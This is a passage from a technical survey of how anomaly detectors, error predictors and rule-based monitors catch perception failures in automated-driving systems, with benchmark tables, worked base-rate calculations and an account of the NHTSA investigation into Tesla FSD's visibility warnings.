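CE is the cross-entropy, *y* is the correct label, *u* is a target that gives every class the same probability, and *α* is the weight given to outliers. With the 19 classes of Cityscapes, a perfectly trained network would give an outlier a probability of 1/19 for each class, so its softmax score would be 0.95. A pixel on the edge between two classes would score only about 0.5.

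For driving, developers usually cut objects out of everyday photo collections such as COCO and paste them into street scenes. Mu, Chen and Xu (2026), in *LARAD*, argue that this teaches a network to detect foreign textures, so it overlooks a traffic cone or a rubbish bin in the lane because both look normal at the roadside. They made over 6,000 training images by moving such objects from the background of Cityscapes scenes onto the road, so that only the position is wrong.

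Outlier exposure can also make a network worse at its main task. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of a small image classifier, one of them with outliers. The copy trained with outliers was better at detecting most kinds of new object, but its accuracy on familiar objects under changed conditions was more than 10% lower. A driving network trained to give low confidence to unusual inputs may also give low confidence to a pedestrian in fog.

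Vision-language features come from models such as CLIP, which learned from 400 million pairs of images and captions to give an image and its description similar internal numbers. A program can therefore compare part of a picture with phrases. Yan and Elger use this in three steps, without training anything:

1. Software draws a polygon around the road and finds gaps in it, which are areas that the road mask doesn't cover.
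2. CLIP compares each gap with descriptions of the 19 known classes, such as "a photo of a normal car on the road".
3. If CLIP's confidence in one of these exceeds 0.8, the gap gets a score of 0.05. Otherwise it gets 0.99.

On real road obstacles from the Fishyscapes benchmark, this raised average precision from Maskomaly's 17.2% to 67.4%. Adding general descriptions such as "an unexpected object on the road" raised it to 75.0%. But the filter will tend to give low scores to familiar objects in the wrong place. A traffic light lying in the lane scores 0.05 if CLIP recognises it.

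He, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation*, combine three kinds of evidence that a pixel belongs to a known class: the segmentation network's confidence (weight 0.7), the similarity of the pixel's features to learned text descriptions (0.2), and the whole image's similarity to those descriptions (0.1). The anomaly score is 1 minus the highest weighted total for any class. The combination is meant to prevent false alarms on clouds and trees, which vary in appearance but are ordinary. On the same Fishyscapes obstacles, average precision rose from 46.0% to 69.5%, but false alarms at high recall also rose, from 4.4% to 8.4% of normal pixels.

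### How testers grade the scores

Four measures are common:

- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous pixel scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5.
- Average precision (AP) is the same calculation as for detectors, with pixels in place of boxes.
- The false-positive rate at 95% recall (FPR95) is the share of normal pixels above the threshold that catches 95% of anomalous pixels.
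- Component-level F1 counts objects. Software joins neighbouring flagged pixels into regions and compares these with the labelled objects. With TP objects found, FP false regions and FN objects missed, F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), which testers average over several overlap thresholds.

AUROC makes a detector look better than it is when anomalies are rare. In Yan and Elger's comparison on the Fishyscapes obstacles, maximum softmax has an AUROC of 87.0% but an AP of only 6.0%. In an image with 1,000 anomalous pixels and 999,000 normal ones, even a detector with an FPR95 of 5% would wrongly flag 49,950 normal pixels while catching 950 anomalous ones.

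All the pixel measures give more weight to large objects. Suppose a picture contains an overturned trailer of 40,000 pixels and a box of 400 pixels, and the detector flags the whole trailer, misses the box and wrongly flags a manhole cover. Its pixel recall is 99%, but its object-level F1 is 2/(2 + 1 + 1) = 0.5.

### Three benchmarks

*Fishyscapes* (2019) introduced two sets of street scenes. In Static, software pastes objects into Cityscapes images. Lost & Found uses real hazards from an earlier dataset recorded with the same setup as Cityscapes. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) separated the task into an anomaly track, which covers any object of an unseen category, and an obstacle track, which covers anything on the road, known or unknown. RoadAnomaly is a small collection of photographs from the internet.

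| Test set | Validation images | Test images | What is in them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes Static | 30 | 1,000 | pasted objects |
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | 100 | 275 | small real obstacles |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomaly | 10 | 100 | varied, often large objects |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacle | 30 | 327 | small hazards, some at night or in bad weather |
| RoadAnomaly | 60 | none | animals, rocks, debris |

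Methods tested on these benchmarks normally treat the 19 Cityscapes classes as known and everything else as anomalous. The organisers of Fishyscapes and SegmentMeIfYouCan keep the test labels private, which makes it harder for developers to tune a method to the test. The labels of the validation images and of RoadAnomaly are public, and these sets are so small that a few pictures can change a result. Maskomaly's AP on RoadAnomaly is 80.8% in Mu and colleagues' table but 73.2% in Yan and Elger's own run, so a lead of two or three points is weak evidence that one method is better.

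### Results in 2026

These are results on SegmentMeIfYouCan's test images. The rows for maximum softmax and Mahalanobis come from He and colleagues, and the rest from Mu and colleagues, whose own method is LARAD:

| Method | Main signal | Anomaly AP | Anomaly FPR95 | Obstacle AP | Obstacle FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | pixel confidence | 28.0% | 72.0% | 15.7% | 16.6% |
| Mahalanobis | feature distance | 20.0% | 87.0% | 20.1% | 13.1% |
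| PixOOD | feature distance | 68.9% | 54.3% | 88.9% | 0.30% |
| RbA | masks | 90.9% | 11.6% | 91.8% | 0.50% |
| UNO | masks | 96.3% | 2.0% | 93.2% | 0.20% |
| MultiShiftSeg | pixel scores | 91.9% | 4.9% | 95.3% | 0.07% |
| LARAD | masks and layout | 96.6% | 2.5% | 90.6% | 0.07% |

The simple scores perform far worse than the mask-based methods, but this is partly because the newer methods also use better networks. He and colleagues ran ODIN, a variant of the softmax score that divides the logits by a constant, on a Mask2Former network. It reached an AP of 91.5% on the anomaly track, close to the specialised methods, but 1.4% on the Lost & Found obstacles. A modern network with a simple score may therefore be good enough to detect a cow in the road but useless for detecting a small box.

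The best methods score lower when they are evaluated by object rather than by pixel. On the anomaly track, He and colleagues' method has a pixel AP of 95.1% but a component F1 of only 48.7%. Its F1 on the obstacle track is 70.1%. Maximum softmax has an F1 of 5.4% on the anomaly track and 6.3% on the obstacle track.

No method in these comparisons leads on both large and small objects. LARAD has the highest AP on the anomaly track but reaches only 77.8% on Lost & Found, where PixOOD reaches 93.6%. Mu and colleagues attribute LARAD's lower score there to its reliance on the layout of the scene, which helps little with a tiny isolated obstacle. PixOOD does worse on large objects, with an AP of only 68.9% on the anomaly track. It compares each patch of the image with 1,000 stored reference points per class, using features from the general vision model DINOv2.

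The fairest test of outlier training is one method with and without it. Yan and Elger list both versions of RbA, which looks for regions that every known class rejects:

| Test set | AP without outliers | AP with outliers | FPR95 without | FPR95 with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | 61.0% | 70.8% | 10.6% | 6.3% |
| Fishyscapes Static | 59.1% | 75.5% | 17.7% | 3.5% |
| RoadAnomaly | 78.5% | 85.4% | 11.8% | 6.9% |

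Training with outliers helps on all three datasets. The gain is largest on Static, where the test objects are pasted in much like the training outliers, so some of it probably comes from recognising pasted objects. But a method can do well without outlier training. PixOOD uses none, and its APs of 93.6% on Lost & Found and 96.4% on RoadAnomaly are the highest in Mu and colleagues' tables for those sets.

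A choice in the scoring rules can matter more than any of this. de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*, point out that the usual test on LostAndFound, the source of the Fishyscapes obstacles, ignores every pixel outside the road and pavement. They ran a fast version of PixOOD on the same 1,203 images under both rules:

| Pixels that count | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
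| road and pavement only | 87.46% | 1.81% |
| whole image | 0.20% | 70.49% |

The detector flags large parts of the buildings, plants and sky. A car could ignore these areas too, but it would have to rely on the perception system to locate the road, and it would also ignore a deer on the verge.

### When almost every alarm is false

Suppose one frame in 10,000 contains a novel hazard. A detector that judges whole frames raises an alarm for 95% of these and for 3% of ordinary frames. In a million frames there are 100 hazards:

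| | Frames | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| With a novel hazard | 100 | 95 |
| Without one | 999,900 | 29,997 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 30,092 |

Only 95 of the 30,092 alarms are real, or about 0.3%. In general, if *π* is the share of frames with a hazard, *r* the recall and *a* the false-alarm rate, the share of real alarms is

*rπ* / [*rπ* + *a*(1 − *π*)]

Raising the recall to 100% would hardly change this. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 3% to about 0.0095%, or one ordinary frame in 10,500.

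At ten frames a second, the detector would flag about 1,080 ordinary frames an hour, so a car that braked at every alarm would be undrivable. But the same detector would be quite useful to engineers searching recordings before deployment, because they would look at 30,092 frames instead of a million and still see 95 of the 100 hazards. CODA's search was only slightly more selective, since reviewers kept about one in a hundred of the scenes it proposed.

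Requiring an alarm in three consecutive frames would cut the false-alarm rate to 0.0027% if errors in successive frames were independent, but an odd shadow or a manhole cover stays in view and can trigger false alarms in several frames in a row. Grouping pixels into objects can also help. The method Zhu and colleagues describe in *Beyond Pixel Uncertainty* proposes boxes around whole objects, then smooths the results over successive frames. They report that this reduces the FPR95 of earlier methods by up to 37.45%.

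The published pixel rates can't be put into this formula. LARAD's obstacle FPR95 of 0.07% would mean an average of about 1,470 falsely flagged pixels per two-megapixel image. If these pixels were spread over all images and one flagged pixel were enough for an alarm, every frame would raise a false alarm. If they filled a few images completely, only 0.07% of frames would. The pixel recall can't be used either, because the 5% of anomalous pixels missed could be the edges of large objects or the whole of many small ones. The organisers also chose the images for the unusual objects in them, whereas most of what a car drives past is ordinary.

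Lidar data has the same problem. *ReinSeg* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) tested a detector on 1,960 scans in which 87,499 of 193.9 million points were anomalous, about one in 2,200. Adding camera images to a lidar method cut FPR95, the share of normal points flagged when the detector catches 95% of anomalous ones, from 34.85% to 10.61%. At that rate, the detector still flags 20.55 million normal points, or about 10,500 per scan, along with about 42 anomalous points per scan.

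### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Even a perfect novelty detector would not be a perfect error detector, which is why Ferreira and colleagues would judge monitors by the wrong outputs they catch. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define the scope of a network *f* as the set of inputs on which it is right:

*D*(*f*) = {*x* : *f*(*x*) = correct answer for *x*}

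They want a monitor to raise an alarm for every input outside this set. Since the set depends on the network, a software update can change which inputs need an alarm.

Their example is a classifier of small photographs that is right on 93.7% of ordinary test images. At twice the brightness it is right on 80.4%, at three times on 55.2% and at four times on 37.9%. Nobody can say at which point the images become out-of-distribution. Suppose testers draw the line at twice the brightness and mix 1,000 images of that kind with 1,000 ordinary ones. A perfect novelty detector would do this:

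| | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Brightened (alarm) | 804 | 196 |
| Ordinary (no alarm) | 937 | 63 |

The detector makes no mistakes in telling unfamiliar images from ordinary ones, yet four fifths of its alarms are needless and it misses a quarter of the perception errors. Engineers who reviewed only the high-scoring images would never see the 63 errors on ordinary ones. Reviewing a random sample of low-scoring images would at least let them estimate how many such errors there are.

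*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) notes that classifiers often misclassify some of their training images, even though these are in-distribution by definition. Guérin and colleagues found that a monitor works better if engineers remove such images before fitting it. They also compared six monitors in 54 combinations of network and unfamiliar data, and concluded that the usual novelty tests can give a false impression of safety and don't identify the monitor that catches errors best.

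### Whether the scores measure novelty

Li, Lu and colleagues raise a different objection, that the common scores don't measure novelty. A softmax score measures whether the network is unsure which known label to assign, and a feature distance measures whether the features are unusual. Training a network only to separate known classes does not require it to learn the features that distinguish a new one.

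A classifier trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks told them apart with 95% accuracy. When it was then shown dogs, their features overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats. The Mahalanobis score separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. In a test of scores based on logits across 14 larger networks, thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar ones.

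Larger models reduce the problem slowly. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the features of images labeled as familiar or unfamiliar, to see how well any score based on those features could do. Even with features from the largest DINOv2 model, the classifier's AUROC was more than 5 percentage points below perfect. Practical scores did worse because they use all the features, including many that are irrelevant. Keeping only the most useful features raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score by more than 10 percentage points on average, but those features were different for each kind of unfamiliar image, so engineers can't select them without knowing which kind to expect.

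Estimating how common an input is in the training data doesn't solve this either. By Bayes' rule, the odds that *x* is novel are proportional to

*p*(*x* | novel) / *p*(*x* | training)

and a model of the training data gives only the denominator. Suppose familiar inputs follow a normal distribution around 0 and novel ones a normal distribution around 2, both with variance 1. The values −2 and 2 are equally rare in training, so a density score treats them alike. But the ratio is 7.4 at 2 and 0.0025 at −2, so the first is probably novel and the second almost certainly isn't, unless novel inputs are very common.

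Guérin and colleagues concede that a classifier can't correctly label an object that belongs to none of its classes, so detecting that the object is novel also detects an error. This partly supports the use of novelty scores. It applies to the mattress, but not to a pedestrian missed on an ordinary street. It also applies less well to a car than to a classifier, because a car can avoid a mattress without knowing what it is.

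Some of the scores' poor results are partly due to flawed tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found a benchmark that included one of the training classes among its "unfamiliar" images. Removing that class raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. The paper presents this as complementary to Li, Lu and colleagues' argument, though, and also finds a gap between what a detector can achieve with and without examples of the unfamiliar data.

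The best defence of these scores is probably practical. PixOOD and the mask-based methods find cows, rocks and lost cargo that nobody labelled for them, and Li, Lu and colleagues accept that training on many classes generally helps. Before deployment, a score only has to move useful frames towards the top of a reviewer's list, and a false alarm takes a few seconds to dismiss. But a new object with the features of a familiar one, like the dogs among the cats, stays near the bottom of the list. Reviewers will find it only by chance or by using a method that doesn't depend on the same features.

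## Predicting a detector's errors without labels

Anomaly scores measure how unfamiliar an image is, but many errors occur on images that look ordinary. Introspection is a method for predicting the errors directly. Engineers train a second network on labelled images to recognise the internal signals that accompany a detector's errors, and can then use it to find probable errors in unlabelled images.

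### Learning from known errors

Researchers at the University of Warwick have tried this on several detectors. Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues (2024), in *Run-time Introspection of 2D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems*, use four steps:

1. They divide a set of labelled driving images into parts of 60%, 20% and 20%, and train the detector on the largest.
2. They run the detector on the other two parts and calculate its mAP for each frame. If this is below 0.5, they mark the frame as an error. They also save the frame's activations, the numbers produced by the last layer of the detector's backbone, which is the part that turns an image into features.
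3. On one of these two parts, they train a second network, the predictor, to predict the mark from the activations.
4. They test the predictor on the remaining part.

The trained predictor needs only the activations, which are available whenever the detector runs. Step 2 uses images the detector was not trained on because a detector makes unusually few errors on its training images, which would leave the predictor few examples of errors to learn from.

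Before training the predictor, Yatbaz and colleagues set all but the strongest activations to zero, which they call activation shaping. For example, keeping the top quarter of the values 0.1, 0.4, 0.2, 3.0, 0.3, 0.1, 1.5 and 0.2 leaves only the 3.0 and the 1.5. Shaping cut the share of errors the predictor missed from 24% to 11% with the detector FCOS on BDD, a large set of American driving images. They compared the shaped activations with a simpler input from earlier research, the mean, maximum and standard deviation of each feature's activations.

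The error mark is a crude measure of whether the detector missed something dangerous. Yatbaz and colleagues merged all labels into two classes, vehicles and people. Suppose a frame shows ten cars and a pedestrian, and the detector finds the pedestrian and seven of the cars, with no false detections. Average precision is 1.0 for people and 0.7 for vehicles, so the mAP is 0.85 and the frame counts as correct, even if one of the missed cars is directly ahead. In one of their examples, Faster R-CNN missed a cyclist the car might have hit, and the frame still counted as correct.

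The predictors worked fairly well on images from the dataset they had learned from, and badly on the other one. These are their AUROCs, where 0.5 is guessing:

| Test images | Detector | Shaped activations, same dataset | Shaped activations, other dataset | Summary statistics, same dataset | Summary statistics, other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | FCOS | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.83 | 0.61 |
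| KITTI | Faster R-CNN | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| KITTI | YOLOv8 | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| BDD | FCOS | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| BDD | Faster R-CNN | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| BDD | YOLOv8 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.53 |

KITTI comes from Karlsruhe, Germany. Both datasets show ordinary traffic, and the two classes were the same, so switching between the datasets is a much milder change than a mattress in the lane. In four of the six transfers with shaped activations, the predictor still caught at least 99% of the errors, but only because it flagged nearly every frame.

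Even within a single dataset, a predictor with a good AUROC can miss many errors. The shaped-activation predictor missed 49% of FCOS's errors on KITTI. *Introspection of 2D Object Detection using Processed Neural Activation Patterns*, by Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues, reports that KITTI has about ten correct frames for every error, so a predictor can score well mainly by recognising correct frames.

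The predictors were also better at recognising large errors than small ones. For YOLOv8 on KITTI, the AUROC was 0.95 when only frames with an mAP below 0.4 counted as errors, and 0.64 when the threshold was 0.7. Some of the extra errors at the higher threshold involve distant objects that hardly matter for safety, but missing a single pedestrian can also be a small error as measured by mAP.

### Lidar detectors and computing cost

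Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues (2024), in *Run-time Monitoring of 3D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems*, applied the method to lidar with a stricter mark. A frame is an error if even one labelled object has no predicted box that overlaps it with an IoU above 0.7. They also tested whether earlier layers of the network give better warning than the last one:

| Input to the predictor | AUROC, PointPillars on KITTI | AUROC, CenterPoint on nuScenes | Time per frame |
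|---|---|---|---|
| Processed lidar points, before the backbone | 0.842 | 0.920 | 11.5 ms |
| Middle layer | 0.837 | 0.933 | 2.0 ms |
| Last layer | 0.804 | 0.892 | 1.8 ms |
| All three combined | 0.831 | 0.929 | 2.0 ms |
| Summary statistics | 0.600 | 0.732 | not given |

The earlier layers did better on both datasets. Lidar points are sparse, and well under 1% of the last layer's activations were above zero, so activation shaping would have had almost nothing to remove. The summary statistics, which transferred best between the camera datasets, performed worst on lidar. The study did not test whether any predictor transferred between the lidar datasets.

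On nuScenes, the middle-layer predictor caught 91% of the errors but also flagged 21% of the correct frames. The combined predictor caught 86% and flagged 14%. Engineers sorting recordings might prefer the middle-layer predictor because false alarms do less harm in a review than on the road, where a passenger might prefer the combined one.

Computing time also matters less before deployment. In the camera study, preparing the shaped activations took 75 milliseconds per frame and the prediction took another 3, compared with about 8 in total for the summary statistics. A car that processes ten frames a second has only 100 milliseconds for each, but an engineer testing before deployment could run the slower method over a million recorded frames in about 22 hours on one machine, plus the detector's running time.

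### Predicting errors from the driving conditions

Another approach is to predict errors from the scene, for instance from darkness, rain or a blurred image. An assessor is a small model that predicts how well a larger one will do on a particular input. Researchers have mainly used assessors to forecast the performance of language models. Martí-Pérez (2025), in *Predictability in Autonomous Driving Systems*, describes one for traffic-sign detection, developed with Renault, which funds the work. The assessor *M* learns to satisfy

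*M*(*φ*(*I*), *S*) ≈ *V*(*I*, *S*)

where *I* is a camera frame, *S* is the detector, and *V* is the mean IoU between the detector's boxes and the labelled sign. The features *φ*(*I*) include the car's position and speed, the time, the weather, the camera's calibration, the roughness of the road, and measures of blur, contrast and brightness.

Martí-Pérez aims to predict an error before the detector processes the frame. However, the features include the detector's own confidence, which is available only afterwards, so an advance warning would have to do without it. Including position as a feature could also mislead engineers who want to use the assessor elsewhere. Position may help on roads where the assessor has learned which signs cause errors, but coordinates in a new city match nothing it has learned.

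The paper describes a design and reports no accuracy figures. Martí-Pérez plans to move from whole frames to single boxes, add real failures from Waymo's disengagement reports, and extend the assessor to vision-language models that drive. He also wants to rate scenes on scales of difficulty, such as how much of an object is hidden, so the assessor could predict performance on new combinations of difficulties.

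Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, built a monitor whose rules people can read. It sorts images into groups by weather, type of road, time of day, blur, brightness, contrast and clearness. Each group has a typical example, the prototype, and a rule for predicting whether the detector will miss something. The groups are fuzzy, meaning that an image can belong to one partly. If *d* is an image's distance from the prototype and *σ* is the spread of the group, the degree of membership is

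*μ* = 1 / (1 + *d*²/*σ*²)

An image identical to the prototype has a membership of 1, and one at distance *σ* has 0.5.

Salvi and colleagues ran the detector YOLOv5 on images from BDD100K, using 6,127 to learn the rules and 2,626 to test them. The program found ten groups of images and classified the detector as reliable in eight. The two unreliable groups were clear nights on city streets with very low brightness and contrast, and overcast days on city streets with certain brightness and contrast values. Salvi and colleagues used these results to write an operational design domain that permits clear, partly cloudy, overcast and snowy weather but excludes those two groups.

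They then tested the monitor inside that domain. Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost are here the shares of images with a caught error, a missed error and a needless alarm:

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random alarms | 0.202 | 0.194 | 0.236 |
| Decision tree | 0.193 | 0.221 | 0.206 |
| Neural network | 0.033 | 0.442 | 0.050 |
| Fuzzy rules | 0.018 | 0.397 | 0.014 |

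The fuzzy rules have the lowest safety gain in this table, although Salvi and colleagues claim in their abstract that they increase safety more than other monitors do. The rules caught about 4% of the errors. Their availability cost is low because they raised very few alarms, of which 55% were right, compared with 46% of the random ones. The rules caught none of the errors in a narrower test that counted only missed objects in the car's path, but this is weak evidence because there were only about a dozen such cases.

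Salvi and colleagues attribute the low gain to the choice of conditions, since a monitor can add little where the detector is already reliable. But the detector missed something in about 41% of the images in these "reliable" conditions, so a monitor had many errors to detect. The written conditions are probably more useful than the alarms, because an engineer can read them, disagree with them and test them.

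### Estimating accuracy in a new city

Suppose a company has labelled images from one city and only unlabelled recordings from the next. Salvi and colleagues' safety calculation includes a sum that it could use:

estimated error rate = sum of *q*ₖ × *e*ₖ over all conditions *k*

Here *e*ₖ is the error rate in condition *k*, measured on labelled images from the first city, and *q*ₖ is the share of the new city's images that fall into that condition. Salvi and colleagues applied the sum only to the data from which they had learned the conditions, with a margin for the limited number of images in each. For a new city, the calculation might look like this:

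| Condition | Error rate, first city | Share of images, first city | Share of images, new city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, day | 4% | 60% | 30% |
| Dry, night | 10% | 25% | 30% |
| Rain, day | 12% | 10% | 20% |
| Rain, night | 30% | 5% | 20% |
| All | | 7.6% | 12.6% |

The bottom row gives the overall error rates. The estimate rises from 7.6% to 12.6% only because the new city is wetter and its recordings contain more night driving. This calculation assumes that the detector's error rate in each condition is the same in both cities. If the new city has trams that the detector never learned to recognize, and they add five percentage points to the error rate in every condition, the true rate is 17.6% but the estimate stays at 12.6%.

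An introspection predictor offers another estimate. Let *r* be the share of errors it catches, *f* the share of correct frames it wrongly flags, and *e* the unknown error rate. The share of frames it flags is then *a* = *re* + *f*(1 − *e*), which gives

*e* = (*a* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

The combined lidar predictor had *r* = 0.863 and *f* = 0.135 on nuScenes. If it flagged 40% of the frames in a new city, the estimated error rate would be 36%. This assumes that *r* and *f* stay the same, which the camera results give little reason to expect. If the predictor flagged every frame, the formula would give an impossible 119%, and the engineers would know that something was wrong. They could miss a smaller change. If *f* rose to 0.25 in a city where the true error rate was 10%, the estimate would be a plausible 24%.

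Vogt, Buehler and Schutera (2023), in *Defensive Perception*, do without a trained predictor. They run a segmentation network five times on the same image, each time randomly switching off about a fifth of its internal values, and measure how much the answers differ. If class *i* gets a share *h*ᵢ of the runs for one pixel, the uncertainty is

*u* = 1 − exp(max *h*ᵢ) / [sum of exp(*h*ᵢ) over the classes that occur]

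A pixel's uncertainty is 0 if all five runs label it road, and 0.45 if three label it road and two label it car. The image's uncertainty is the average over its pixels.

Vogt and colleagues trained networks only on daytime or clear-weather images and compared the uncertainty with the true error on images from other conditions. The rank correlation was 0.77 at night, 0.68 at dawn, 0.71 in rain and 0.66 in snow, about the same as on familiar images (0.68 by day and 0.74 in clear weather). Unlike the Warwick predictors, this measure remained useful when conditions changed. But a rank correlation shows only how well the uncertainty orders images by error, so converting the uncertainty into an error rate still requires some labelled images from the new conditions. The method also cannot detect errors that every run shares. If all five runs label a mattress as road, the uncertainty is 0.

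### Choosing which images to label

The safest use of a predictor is to decide which images people should label. Suppose a company has 100,000 unlabelled images from a new city, and the predictor flags 10,000. Annotators label 500 from each group, chosen at random:

| Group | Images | Labelled | Errors found | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 500 | 200 | 40% |
| Not flagged | 90,000 | 500 | 25 | 5% |

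The estimated error rate for the city is 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 5% = 8.5%. Unlike the estimates without labels, this one does not assume the predictor works as well in the new city as in the old one. If the predictor were useless, the two groups would have similar error rates, and the weighted average would still be a fair estimate.

Labelling only the flagged images would miss about 4,500 of the estimated 8,500 errors, because the unflagged group is so much larger. A random sample of 1,000 images would estimate the error rate about as precisely as sampling the two groups separately, but it would find only about 85 errors, compared with 225. The predictor is therefore useful mainly for finding more errors for engineers to study.

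### When the predictor fails with the detector

A predictor learns from labelled errors. In the Warwick camera studies, only labels for vehicles and people counted. If the detector missed a mattress but found all the cars, step 2 would mark the frame as correct, and the predictor would learn to associate the frame's activations with success. Adding more recordings of the same kind would not help unless someone also labelled the mattresses.

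Like an anomaly score based on the detector's features, the predictor can't flag a mattress that produces the same activations as an empty road. Darkness can hide familiar objects in a similar way. In one dimly lit KITTI scene, Faster R-CNN missed two pedestrians and a cyclist, and the predictor classified the frame as correct.

This may not happen every time. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest that activations may indicate an object that the labels leave out, and the lidar results show that earlier layers can contain useful information that the last layer has lost. A tester could check whether the predictor warns of a new object by removing every frame with a cyclist from the training data of both the detector and the predictor. The tester would then compare how often the predictor flags frames with a missed cyclist and similar frames without one. If the two rates are equal, the predictor gives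 no warning of cyclists. A good result would be only weak evidence that the predictor also warns of other new objects, such as mattresses.

Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), relies on cameras alone, and the driver must be ready to take over. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it added software to detect when the cameras' view had deteriorated and warn the driver. On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded its investigation of this software to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles. The agency must complete this step before it can seek a recall, according to Malay Mail's *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine crashes* (2026).

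NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare, or warned the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions with late or missing warnings. In each of these, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, so the detector and the warning system failed together.

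Tesla began work on an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it submitted a report on the fatal crash, which had happened the previous November. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. When NHTSA upgraded the investigation, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. It also believed that gaps in Tesla's data and labelling could have led to under-reporting of such crashes. The agency describes all this as grounds for concern but does not conclude in these documents that the cars have a defect.

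In July NHTSA asked Tesla for evidence useful for assessing an error predictor. Its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) covers the visibility conditions the system cannot recognise, the number of fog, glare and dust examples in the data used to train and test the warning software, the alarm threshold, and the numbers of correct, false and missed alarms. The agency also asked why a 2024 update had changed the warning from red to yellow and removed its chime, since a correct prediction is of little use if the driver doesn't notice it. Most of these answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline to 23 September for eight other questions, including one about changes meant to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility.

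Engineers can look for this kind of joint failure before release by repeating the smoke test from the hazard checklist with fog and glare, and recording when the warning software raises an alarm. The alarm has to come before the detector loses the vehicle ahead, and early enough for someone to act on it. A car at 100 km/h travels 28 metres during each second of delay.

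## Checking perception with rules and symbolic explanations

A predictor trained on a detector's known errors is least useful for errors that nobody has labelled. Engineers can also write rules about what a road can plausibly contain and have a program check the detector's output against them. For example, they can write a rule against pedestrians four metres wide even if nobody has recorded the detector reporting one. When an output breaks a rule, the program can explain the alarm by naming the rule.

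### When an explanation can reveal an error

An explanation can reveal perception errors only if it differs between correct and incorrect detections. Suppose a system explains each pedestrian detection as "upright shape, two legs, near the kerb", and gives this explanation for both real people and life-sized posters at bus stops. This plausible explanation doesn't help an engineer find the posters.

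Bayes' rule shows how much an explanation *E* is worth:

odds of an error, given *E* = odds of an error beforehand × *p*(*E* | wrong) / *p*(*E* | right)

If *E* is equally likely whether perception is right or wrong, the fraction is 1 and the odds stay the same. If *E* is ten times as likely when perception is wrong, observing *E* raises the probability of an error from one in 1,000 to about one in 100.

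A program that computes its explanation only from the list of detected objects can't reveal a missed object, because an empty lane and a lane with an undetected mattress give it the same list. To tell the two apart, it needs other information, such as another sensor's output, earlier frames or the behaviour of other cars. Wrong labels and sizes are easier to find, because the output itself may be implausible.

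### Simple rules on real detectors

*Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) implements rules as short functions that count suspicious outputs. One rule projects the lidar detector's boxes onto the camera image and counts those that no camera box overlaps. Any such box means at least one of the two detectors is wrong. Another rule flags three vehicle boxes that overlap heavily, since three vehicles can't occupy the same space. Each rule took 28 lines of code.

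Kang and colleagues ran both rules on the output of real detectors on nuScenes, then checked 50 flagged cases per rule by hand. The detectors had made an error in 98% of the cases the first rule flagged and in all of those the second flagged. On video from a street camera, a rule that flags vehicles that flicker in and out of view was right in 96% of cases. Some of the errors the rules found in this video had confidence scores around the 94th percentile of all boxes, so engineers who reviewed only uncertain detections would have missed them.

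These percentages are less impressive than they look. The camera detector had an mAP of only 10.6% on nuScenes before further training, so a randomly chosen frame might well have contained an error too. Kang and colleagues also didn't measure how many errors the rules missed. They couldn't run the flicker rule on nuScenes because the images they used were half a second apart.

The rules also helped repair the camera detector. When it missed a vehicle that the lidar detector had found, a program added the lidar box to the camera's training labels. Training on these labels raised the camera detector's mAP from 10.6% to 14.1% without any new human labelling.

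Some errors are hard to capture in a single rule. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (2022) addresses these by grouping what different models and sensors report about the same object and linking the groups over time.

### Reasonableness monitors

The rules above compare boxes and need no knowledge of what pedestrians or cones are like. Gilpin's MIT doctoral thesis, *Anomaly Detection Through Explanations* (2020), adds such knowledge through a "reasonableness monitor", a rule-based checker attached to one component of the car. The monitor translates the component's output into simple statements, looks up related facts in a database of common sense, and applies rules to decide whether the output is reasonable. It then reports the result with the facts and rules used to reach it.

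One rule appears in the slides for Gilpin's thesis defence (2020), also titled *Anomaly Detection Through Explanations*:

*x* is animate, and *x* is found near *y* ⇒ it is reasonable that *x* moves across *y*

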